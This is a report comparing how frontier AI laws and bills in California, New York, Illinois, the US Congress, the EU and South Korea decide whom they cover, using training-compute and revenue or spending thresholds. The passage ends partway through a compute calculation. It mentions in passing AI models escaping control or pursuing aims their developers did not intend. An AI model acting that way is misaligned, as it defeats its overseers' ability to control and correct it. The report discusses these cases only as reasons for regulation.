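# Which actors should AI governance target? Criteria based on computing power and criteria based on market size

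## What does it mean to choose whom AI rules apply to?

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and institutions that governments and companies use to try to steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Anyone who drafts an AI law has to decide its scope, meaning the cases to which it applies. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, divides scope into what a regulation covers, whom it applies to, where it applies and from when. The paper deals with the "what" and leaves the "whom" aside as a difficult question that deserves its own paper.

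Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that by December 2026 members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The July version of one of them, the FRONTIER Act, tied its requirements to the size of the developer. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, argued that the law should not treat every developer alike, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A legislature that wants to treat developers differently needs a test to sort them, and most of the available tests measure either computing power or market size.

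### Who does what in the AI supply chain

The AI supply chain starts with chips, most of which Nvidia designs. Its share of the graphics processors that run AI is above 80%, according to *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Nvidia sends its designs to contract manufacturers, above all TSMC of Taiwan, whose leadership stated in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators (chips specialised for this work) rely on TSMC technology. TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. These firms control how many chips exist and how powerful they are, but they have much less say over what buyers do with them.

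Data centres house thousands of the chips, and cloud companies rent out time on them. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud together hold over 60% of the world cloud market, according to the OECD, while smaller firms such as CoreWeave and Crusoe rent out computing for AI alone. A company that owns or rents out this equipment is a compute provider. It decides who gets access, and it can check a customer's identity, keep records and measure how much computation the customer uses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) also examines "workload classification", or working out whether a customer is training a model or doing something else.

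A model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Mistral, chooses the training data and method, tests the model and sets the terms on which others may use it. Developers that train the most capable general-purpose models are called frontier developers. Other companies build on the model. For example, a software firm might turn it into an assistant for banks. The bank that buys the assistant decides which tasks to give it, and the results affect the bank's customers.

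Knowledge is scattered along this chain in an awkward way. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how people will use them. The firms that adapt a model are often smaller and less expert than the developer, though they fit it to the setting where harm would occur. Users understand their own purposes best and may never have heard of the failures that the developer found. Nobody sees or controls the whole. Reed and colleagues conclude that a law which puts every obligation on one party makes that party answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. (A warning about words: the EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and the user a "deployer", whereas many writers, Reed and colleagues among them, use "deployer" for the firm in between.)

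One company can also have several roles. *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), divides the chain into five layers: computing hardware, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. In the early 2000s, the large listed American firms in its sample worked in two of these layers on average. They now work in three or four, and some work in all five. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, are at the frontier of model development but sell little computing to outsiders. Google would therefore fall under both a rule for compute providers and a rule for developers, while OpenAI might fall only under the latter.

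Which AI companies a regulator would treat as "the most important" depends on how it measures importance. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, extracted links between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. Google has the most links, Nvidia reaches the most organisations within two steps downstream, and TSMC scores highest on a measure of how far upstream a supplier sits. The search started from 36 model providers, so it covers that part of the industry best.

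### What triggers a duty, and who must carry it out

A trigger is the fact that brings a duty into force, and the duty-holder is the person or organisation that must fulfil it. In many countries, a car needs regular inspection once it reaches a certain age. The car's age is the trigger, and its owner is the duty-holder. People debating AI rules often confuse the two.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, compare three approaches. Under model-based regulation, whether duties apply depends on a property of a model, such as the amount of computation used to train it. Under entity-based regulation, it depends on a property of an organisation, such as its yearly spending. Under use-based regulation, it depends on the task someone gives the system, such as screening job applicants. A facility can also trigger duties. Executive Order 14110, which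 President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting on computing clusters as well as on models.

AI regulation first targeted particular uses. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) explains that before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, most AI systems did one narrow job, such as telling malignant tumours from benign ones, within a business already familiar to regulators. Regulators could extend their existing rules for medical devices or lending. A general-purpose model does not belong to any one such business, because its developer sells it for uses that nobody has listed. Much of what outsiders know about the model is also limited to what the developer chose to disclose. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, likewise separates regulating how AI is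 used within a country from regulating how ever more capable AI is developed at the global frontier, and thinks the first is far easier.

A rule can place a duty on someone other than the actor whose activity triggers it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the 2023 order rested on the assumption that cloud companies could recognise and report their customers' large training runs. The customer's training run was the trigger, but the cloud company would have done the reporting. Hadfield's own proposal would also give buyers part of the enforcement work. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government, and commercial buyers would face penalties if they bought a model without checking its registration, much as employers face penalties for not checking that a new employee may legally work. If a serious danger came to light, the government could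 suspend a model's registration and so halt its sale.

Lawmakers also choose what the rules require. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a hybrid in which a single large model brings its developer under the law, but the law then covers the whole organisation, including how it protects trade secrets and checks on staff who might sabotage its systems. They would prefer the trigger to depend on the organisation as well.

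### Thresholds and proxies

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity of interest with a fixed value and places entities above that value under more scrutiny than the rest. Many ordinary laws use thresholds. Under the US Fair Labor Standards Act, for example, a business with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue falls below the threshold for "enterprise coverage" and is exempt from certain record-keeping duties. A firm with $499,000 in revenue is therefore treated differently from one with $501,000, though no one supposes that workers' circumstances change at that point. The report notes that most risks likewise vary continuously, while a threshold divides them into two categories.

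Revenue in that example is a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one officials cannot easily measure, here perhaps the ability to handle paperwork. Governments would rather aim AI laws directly at dangerous capabilities, but they need proxies because developers often discover what a system can do only after they have trained it, or even released it, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains. By then it is too late to impose a duty that should have applied during training.

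Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible thresholds into four kinds and give a precedent for each.

| What the threshold measures | Possible AI version | Precedent in other law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | Number of employees | US employers with at most 10 employees are partly exempt from keeping logs of work injuries |
| The cost of development | Cost of the computation behind a model | Plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on their type, need a US clean-air permit |
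| The model | Score on tests of finding software vulnerabilities | US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in accessible parts of children's products |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | Extra EU duties for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |

Bommasani and colleagues also ask when the quantity behind a threshold can be known, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check the result. A developer can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, but has to finish the model to test it and release it to count its users. On outside checks, they cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and few decided that it did. On balance, they advise against using general measures of company size or relying on training computation alone, though they would keep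 computation as an easy-to-apply first filter. They find tests of risk and of downstream impact more promising, but neither is ready for use without better evaluations and better usage data.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes training computation as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. With each extra proxy, the definition may stray further from its purpose, especially once companies have a reason to adjust the number being measured. Toner and Fist, summarising expert workshops from 2023, note that when US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, many customers split large transactions into smaller ones.

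### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Schuett calls a definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulation given the law's objective, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. He ties over-inclusiveness to the legal principle of proportionality and under-inclusiveness to effectiveness.

A threshold creates a trade-off between over-inclusion and under-inclusion. Let *x* be the measured quantity and *T* the threshold, so that duties apply when *x* > *T*. Let *r* be the actual danger and *R* the level at which lawmakers would want to step in if they could observe the danger. The rule is over-inclusive when *x* > *T* but *r* < *R*, and under-inclusive when *x* ≤ *T* but *r* ≥ *R*. Raising *T* reduces over-inclusion but increases under-inclusion, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both, a legislature has to find a measure that follows the danger more closely,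 or combine several measures.

Lawmakers drafting SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, worried first about covering too few models and then about covering too many. The version that the state senate passed in May covered models trained with more than a set amount of computation, or models that could be expected to perform as well as those. It included the second criterion because better methods might let developers reach the same capability with less computation, and the bill would otherwise have missed them. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version dropped that criterion and covered only models that exceeded the computation threshold and also cost more than $100 million to train. Computation gets cheaper, so without the cost threshold the bill would in time have reached developers with modest budgets. The Institute for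 Law & AI's analysis of the two drafts makes clear that joining criteria with "and" rather than "or" narrows a definition.

Use-based rules can also apply too broadly. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs or services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that its wording plausibly covered an employer who posted a job ad on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

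### What a scope rule is for

Whether a rule is over-inclusive depends on its aim, and laws on AI have several. One is to prevent catastrophe, such as mass deaths from an AI-assisted biological weapon. Another is to limit market power. In October 2025, the UK's competition authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, including its AI search features, which allows the authority to impose special rules on the company. A third aim is to protect consumers from unfair or harmful treatment. Toner and Fist stress that disinformation and algorithmic discrimination, among other harms, do not mainly come from the most advanced systems, so a law that covers only those systems would neglect these harms.

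A consumer-protection law should reach a bank that screens loan applicants with a small, old model. A law meant to prevent catastrophes should reach a new laboratory with 200 employees and no revenue that trains a model capable of helping to design pathogens. A competition authority will be most interested in a chip company that supplies nearly every developer. No single measure of size or computing power would rank all three highest.

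Lawmakers also want to spare organisations that cannot bear the cost of compliance, and to use scarce regulators well. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that governments will lack time and technical skill for frontier AI even if they have the money, so every unnecessary case takes attention from a serious one. Both considerations are reasons to regulate fewer actors, but they don't determine which ones. They can also conflict. An exemption for small firms would spare the laboratory in the example, yet a regulator concerned with catastrophe would assign its best people to it. Some drafters respond by creating tiers. Every frontier developer has basic duties, and a "large frontier developer", which also passes a test such as revenue, has heavier ones. Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold that matches the aim of the regulation, then adjusting for what officials can measure.

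### Two families of criteria, and one that fits neither

The most common compute-based criterion is training compute, the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. (FLOP/s, the number of these operations a machine can do per second, is a measure of hardware.) Other compute-based criteria are based on who owns or controls chips and data centres. Market-based criteria are based on an organisation's revenue, market share, users or number of employees.

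Criteria based on computing power and criteria based on market size can each apply to models or to organisations. Training compute is a property of a model, while ownership of a data centre is a property of a company. User numbers can belong to either. The EU's AI Act lists a model's registered users among the factors that may bring it under stricter rules, whereas the EU's law on online platforms counts the users of a service.

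Spending on research and development falls between the computing-based and market-based criteria. Like revenue, it is a financial measure that gives some indication of what a company can afford. But it measures what goes into making AI rather than what customers pay, and for a frontier developer much of it pays for computing. The laboratory with no revenue could therefore meet a spending threshold but none of the market-based ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest research and development spending as a possible trigger for entity-based regulation, counting either all of it or only the part spent on compute.

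## Which criteria do laws and bills use now?

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws aimed at the developers of the most advanced AI models. The European Union and South Korea have laws of their own, and members of the US Congress have made several proposals. Almost all of these use training compute to decide which developers they cover. They differ much more in how they treat a developer's size. Some ignore it, some measure it by revenue, and one bill combines revenue with spending on AI.

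### California's two tiers

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) is usually called SB 53. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) described it at the time as likely the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

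The Act defines a foundation model as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the same figure as in the revoked executive order of 2023. If the definition left out integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers), a developer could lower its count by choosing a different number format. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each completing 10^15 useful operations a second, would need nearly four months to reach 10^26.

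Let *C* be the number of operations used to train a model, and *R* the gross revenue of its developer, together with affiliates, in the preceding calendar year. Then the developer is

- a frontier developer if *C* > 10^26;
- a large frontier developer if *C* > 10^26 and *R* > $500 million.

Revenue therefore matters only once a developer has passed the compute test. A supermarket chain with billions in sales has no obligations under SB 53 unless it trains a frontier model. If it trained one, its grocery sales would put it in the upper tier, because the Act counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI.

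The compute test counts the computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) or other material modification by the developer, so a company can't stay under the limit by training in stages. The developer itself must have used, or intend to use, that much computing power, so a bank that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model using little computing power does not become a frontier developer. A company counts as a frontier developer once it has started a training run that it intends to take past 10^26, even if it hasn't finished the model.

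The revenue criterion includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. Google DeepMind counts as large because of Alphabet's revenue, regardless of its own. The revenue of an investor with a minority stake and no control is not included. Two laboratories with the same model, staff and budget can therefore fall into different tiers because one of them belongs to a conglomerate.

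Every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report on its website when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Comparable disclosures under the EU's AI Act go to regulators instead. Every frontier developer also has to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who report a serious danger.

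A large frontier developer must do all this too. Its main extra duty is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and to review the framework every year. Its transparency reports must also summarise its assessments of those risks and describe the role of outside evaluators. According to ZwillGen (2025), large developers must also report to the state on catastrophic risks from models that they use only internally.

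Large frontier developers also face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have duties too, such as a transparency report, but the Act sets no fine if they don't publish one.

The laboratory described earlier has no revenue, but its model could help to design pathogens. If it trained that model with more than 10^26 operations, California would treat it as a frontier developer. It would have to publish a report when it released the model. Before release, it would have to tell the state about any critical incident, but it would not need a safety framework or an assessment of catastrophic risk. If it reached the same capability with 5 × 10^25 operations, SB 53 would not apply to it. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage,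 in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition determines what developers must assess and report, but it does not affect which developers the Act covers.

### New York tried a cost test first

New York adopted the same rule by amending an earlier law. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version, signed on 27 March 2026, as a substantial overhaul.

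The original RAISE Act set thresholds for training operations and spending on compute, but not for revenue. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), a frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. Most duties fell on "large developers", which had trained at least one such model and, according to PYMNTS, had spent more than $100 million in total on training compute. A laboratory funded by investors could therefore be a large developer without having any customers.

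New York's original Act also covered distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. A distilled model can keep much of the stronger model's ability while its own training uses far fewer than 10^26 operations. The Act counted such a model as a frontier model if its "teacher" was one and the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. But the duties applied only to large developers, so a newcomer that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model would have fallen outside the Act if its total spending was far below $100 million. The clause mainly stopped large developers from treating their own smaller models as exempt.

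The March amendments replaced the cost floor and the distillation clause with California's definitions. The new wording is broader in one respect, because a model trained with more than 10^26 operations now counts whatever its training cost. But a distilled model now counts only if its own training passes that threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* notes that the change to a $500 million revenue test reduces the number of developers in the upper tier. The laboratory with no revenue moves from the group with the most duties to the group with the fewest.

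The final Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's, it has two tiers, and Davis Polk (2026) report that large frontier developers have the most significant obligations, including publishing and following risk frameworks. The Act still differs from California's in some ways. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes it as covering frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, and MultiState list an exemption for academic research, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and charges on large developers to pay for oversight. A university that trained a frontier model for research would thus be exempt because of the kind of institution it is, which neither compute nor revenue measures.

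### Illinois keeps the tests and adds an audit

Illinois adopted both thresholds unchanged in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026. The act applies to developers of foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with annual gross revenue above $500 million (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

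Illinois, however, requires more of the upper tier. Under California's Act, a developer that crosses the $500 million threshold must write and publish a framework. Illinois will also require large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit whether they comply, including whether they follow their framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York requires such audits. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later.

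According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, these laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which in practice means every major frontier developer in the world. The analysis cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful when it was published. If the threshold stays at 10^26, the lower tier will include many developers that are no longer near the frontier, and the laws will rely more on the revenue test to distinguish between developers.

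### Bills in the US Congress

Federal legislators started from the states' definitions and then moved away from them. In 2025, two senators introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a bill with a single threshold, which defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nobody could deploy such a system commercially without taking part in a federal testing programme and providing any material the programme requests, including code and training data. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. A start-up and a trillion-dollar company would have the same duties.

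In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Its definition of a "large frontier developer" largely matches the states' definition. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, unlike the states, the draft sets a revenue threshold even for an ordinary "frontier developer". Compute alone would not have brought a company under the law.

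The draft sets different duties for each tier. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and undergo audits twice a year, while developers in the lower tier must produce transparency reports and incident reports. A company without revenue falls below both tiers, so it could train the most powerful model in the world and have none of these duties until it started selling something. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, as an example of a very well-funded developer without revenue. This exemption is a serious gap in a law about catastrophic risk, because a model can be stolen or escape control before it earns any revenue.

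Much of the public argument over the draft was about whether it should override state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, welcomed the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed the override (Roll Call, 2026). In July the two sponsors introduced a new bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

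The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, has three tiers. To be a frontier developer, an organisation only has to have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or have started to. The revenue floor at the bottom is gone, so Safe Superintelligence would be covered once it started such a run. The upper tiers depend on two sums of money, both counted with affiliates over the preceding 36 months:

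- a large frontier developer has gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in "AI-related development expenditures";
- a very large frontier developer has gross revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such expenditures.

The expenditures are all amounts the company pays or incurs to develop, train, fine-tune, modify, secure or evaluate AI, however its accountants classify them. Over three years, $50 million in revenue averages less than $17 million a year, while $1 billion in spending averages $333 million. The spending threshold is therefore harder for most frontier developers to reach, and the revenue threshold excludes only companies with very little revenue. The FRONTIER Act also repeats its calculation on the first day of each month, whereas a company that first passes $500 million in revenue in March stays in California's lower tier until the next January.

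Because the bill requires a laboratory to meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to enter a higher tier, one with no revenue stays in the lowest tier even if it spends $20 billion. The sponsors therefore only partly closed the gap in the earlier draft, since the law would cover such a laboratory but would never subject it to the stricter requirements.

In the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), each tier has its own duties as well as those of the tiers below it.

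| Tier in the July text | Duties that start at this tier |
| --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Publish a transparency report before or when deploying a model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Publish and follow a safety framework; register with the Commerce Department; have an annual compliance audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Retain a licensed verification organisation, with access to unredacted records at any time, to judge whether the company's precautions are adequate |

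Even the lowest tier has practical consequences. The Secretary of Commerce could order any frontier developer, of any size, to suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Incident reports from small developers would help the government notice such cases. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the July bill, points out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm to have occurred. One of these three is loss of control of a model.

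The definition of "affiliate" in the July text looks like a drafting mistake. California's definition includes a company that controls another directly or through intermediaries, but the FRONTIER Act's mentions only control "through an intermediary". Under a literal reading, a parent company that owned its AI laboratory directly would not be an affiliate, so its revenue and spending would not count towards the laboratory's tier. It is hard to believe that the sponsors intended this, since it would defeat the purpose of counting affiliates.

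The July text would also have barred states from imposing such obligations, and the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that neither the revised version nor the other two main proposals of late 2026 would override stronger state laws, so companies might have to work out their tier under both federal and state law.

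The second of those proposals, the SAFE AI Act, is still an outline. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), its three sponsors promise safety frameworks, incident reporting and transparency from "frontier labs", but they don't define that term by compute or revenue. They were still asking experts for advice on the legislative text. Senator Adam Schiff announced the third, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December 2026. His statement, carried by Targeted News Service, says it targets the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. According to Hashim and colleagues, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Scope matters more in a bill like that, because wrongly covering a company could keep a harmless product off the market, whereas under SB 53 the company would have to publish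 a report it could have skipped.

Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The EU's rebuttable presumption

The EU's AI Act has a lower compute threshold than the American laws, no revenue test for developers, and a way to adjust the result in individual cases. Its rules on general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. All providers of such models have some duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. The European Commission's guidelines suggest 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model able to generate text, speech, images or video is general-purpose.

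The Act places heavier duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These providers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities. The provider of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore have the heaviest duties in Europe but none under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

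A presumption differs from a definition because the provider can argue against it. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. With the notification, it may submit evidence that the model's specific characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it does not present systemic risks. A model trained at great expense for a narrow range of abilities might be such a case. If the evidence does not convince the Commission, the model stays classified as having systemic risk, though the provider can ask for a reassessment later. SB 53 has no such procedure for a developer above 10^26 FLOP.

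The Commission can also bring in a model from below the threshold. It may designate one on its own initiative, or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models above the line. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model;
- the quality or size of the training data;
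- the amount of computation used in training;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- results on benchmarks and evaluations;
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it;
- the number of registered end-users.

The last two are market-based criteria. Unlike California's revenue test, which takes developers with low revenue out of the upper tier, they can help bring a model with many users into the stricter class but don't take out a model with few. Reaching 10,000 business users is only one factor in the Commission's decision. For example, a distilled model trained with 10^24 FLOP and used by 15,000 European firms would stay outside the class unless the Commission designated it.

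The Commission can designate models below the compute threshold, which makes the EU's rule the most flexible of those in force but also the least predictable for developers below that threshold. A company can calculate from its accounts and training records whether it is a large frontier developer in California, but not whether the Commission will designate its model. Company size plays no part in the EU's classification, so the laboratory with no revenue would have the full set of duties if it put its model on the EU market.

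### South Korea's separate tests

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, uses a compute test for some duties and several size tests for others. A presidential decree sets out the details.

The safety duties apply to AI systems whose training took at least 10^26 FLOP and which meet further conditions on the state of their technology and the risk they pose. Operators of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and report the results to the science ministry. Revenue and user numbers do not affect these duties.

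The size tests concern foreign companies. An AI business with no address or office in South Korea must appoint a local representative, whom the authorities can contact and hold responsible, if it meets any one of these conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (around $700 million) in the preceding year;
- revenue of at least 10 billion won (around $7 million) from AI services in the preceding year;
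- an average of at least 1 million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the preceding year.

Because a firm has to meet only one condition, the rule is broad. It can cover a foreign firm that sells an AI service built on someone else's model and has never trained one itself. That makes sense because the government wants someone in the country who can answer for a service that many Koreans use, and the number of operations used in training has little to do with that. The government has said it will hold off on fines for at least the first year.

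### Compute for the boundary, size for the tiers

Most of these laws and bills use a compute threshold to decide which developers are covered, then a size test to decide which of those developers have heavier duties. All three state laws work this way, as does the July text of the FRONTIER Act, whose size test considers spending as well as revenue. The EU has no size test for developers and bases its heavier duties on a second, higher compute threshold. South Korea applies its compute and size tests separately. The clearest exception is the Great American AI Act draft, which also used revenue to decide which developers were covered, but its sponsors abandoned that approach within two months.

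The table compares the instruments with numerical tests. Status is as of early December 2026.

| Instrument | Compute test | Size test | Who is bound | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, with affiliates | Frontier developers; more duties for large ones | In force since January 2026 |
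| New York RAISE Act, original | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute cost; some distilled models | Over $100 million in total compute spending on such models | Large developers | Signed December 2025; replaced March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, final | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | As in California, with an exemption for academic research | In force from January 2027 |
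| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding year | As in California, plus audits of large developers | In force from January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| S. 2938 | More than 10^26 operations | None | Developers of advanced AI systems | Introduced 2025; not passed |
| Great American AI Act draft | Largely as in the states | A revenue floor for all; large tier largely as in the states | Frontier developers with revenue; more duties for large ones | Discussion draft, June 2026; superseded |
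| FRONTIER Act, July text | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; or above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Frontier, large and very large frontier developers | In committee; since revised |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a rebuttable presumption | None for developers; user numbers can support a designation | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Applies since August 2025 |
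| South Korea, safety duties | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus further conditions | None | Operators of the systems | In force since January 2026 |
| South Korea, local representative | None | Total revenue of 1 trillion won, AI service revenue of 10 billion won, or 1 million daily users | Foreign AI businesses without a Korean office | In force since January 2026 |

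## Why do many rules start from training compute?

Lawmakers can know a model's training compute early, and for general-purpose models it has been a fair guide to capability. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the fullest case for using it. They list six properties: training compute tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to reduce without making the model worse, is known before training and release, can be checked by outsiders, and rises with cost. They conclude that it is currently the most suitable measure for finding models that deserve further scrutiny. But they think it should decide very little beyond that, because it is "a very crude proxy for risk".

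### More compute has meant more capable models

Developers train a language model by making it predict the next piece of a text and adjusting its parameters to reduce the error, which they call the loss. Since 2020 several groups of researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises. This pattern is known as a scaling law. In its simplest form,

L = a × C^(−b),

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to their data. Every tenfold increase in compute then reduces the loss by the same percentage, whether the step is from 10^22 to 10^23 or from 10^24 to 10^25.

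The argument needs two more steps to connect loss to the harms that concern legislators. First, models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. Second, more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue aims their developers did not intend, and their failures can do more harm because people rely on them more. Heim and Koessler accept that each step is imperfect. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly, and on a few tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least for a time. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

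The record up to 2024 supported the argument. According to *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, the compute used for notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. The article adds that the leading models arrived in waves. GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 had roughly equal abilities and used similar amounts of compute, so a threshold set just above the compute used in one wave would catch the next. Distillation, more efficient training and models that reason at length before answering have since weakened the link between training compute and ability.

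### Estimating compute before training

A developer has to protect a model against theft while training it, because a thief could copy the model on the day training ends. A duty to do so can depend on training compute, which the developer can estimate beforehand from two numbers that it chooses. These are N, the number of parameters, and D, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data:

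C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process one token, a model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. The formula leaves out some smaller items, but that rarely matters when the two main legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example from the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The Commission puts its training compute at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and the formula gives the same figure.

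Two well-known models from 2024 fall on different sides of the EU's threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well under half of the American 10^26.

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Only these active parameters count in the formula. With 14.8 trillion training tokens,

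6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

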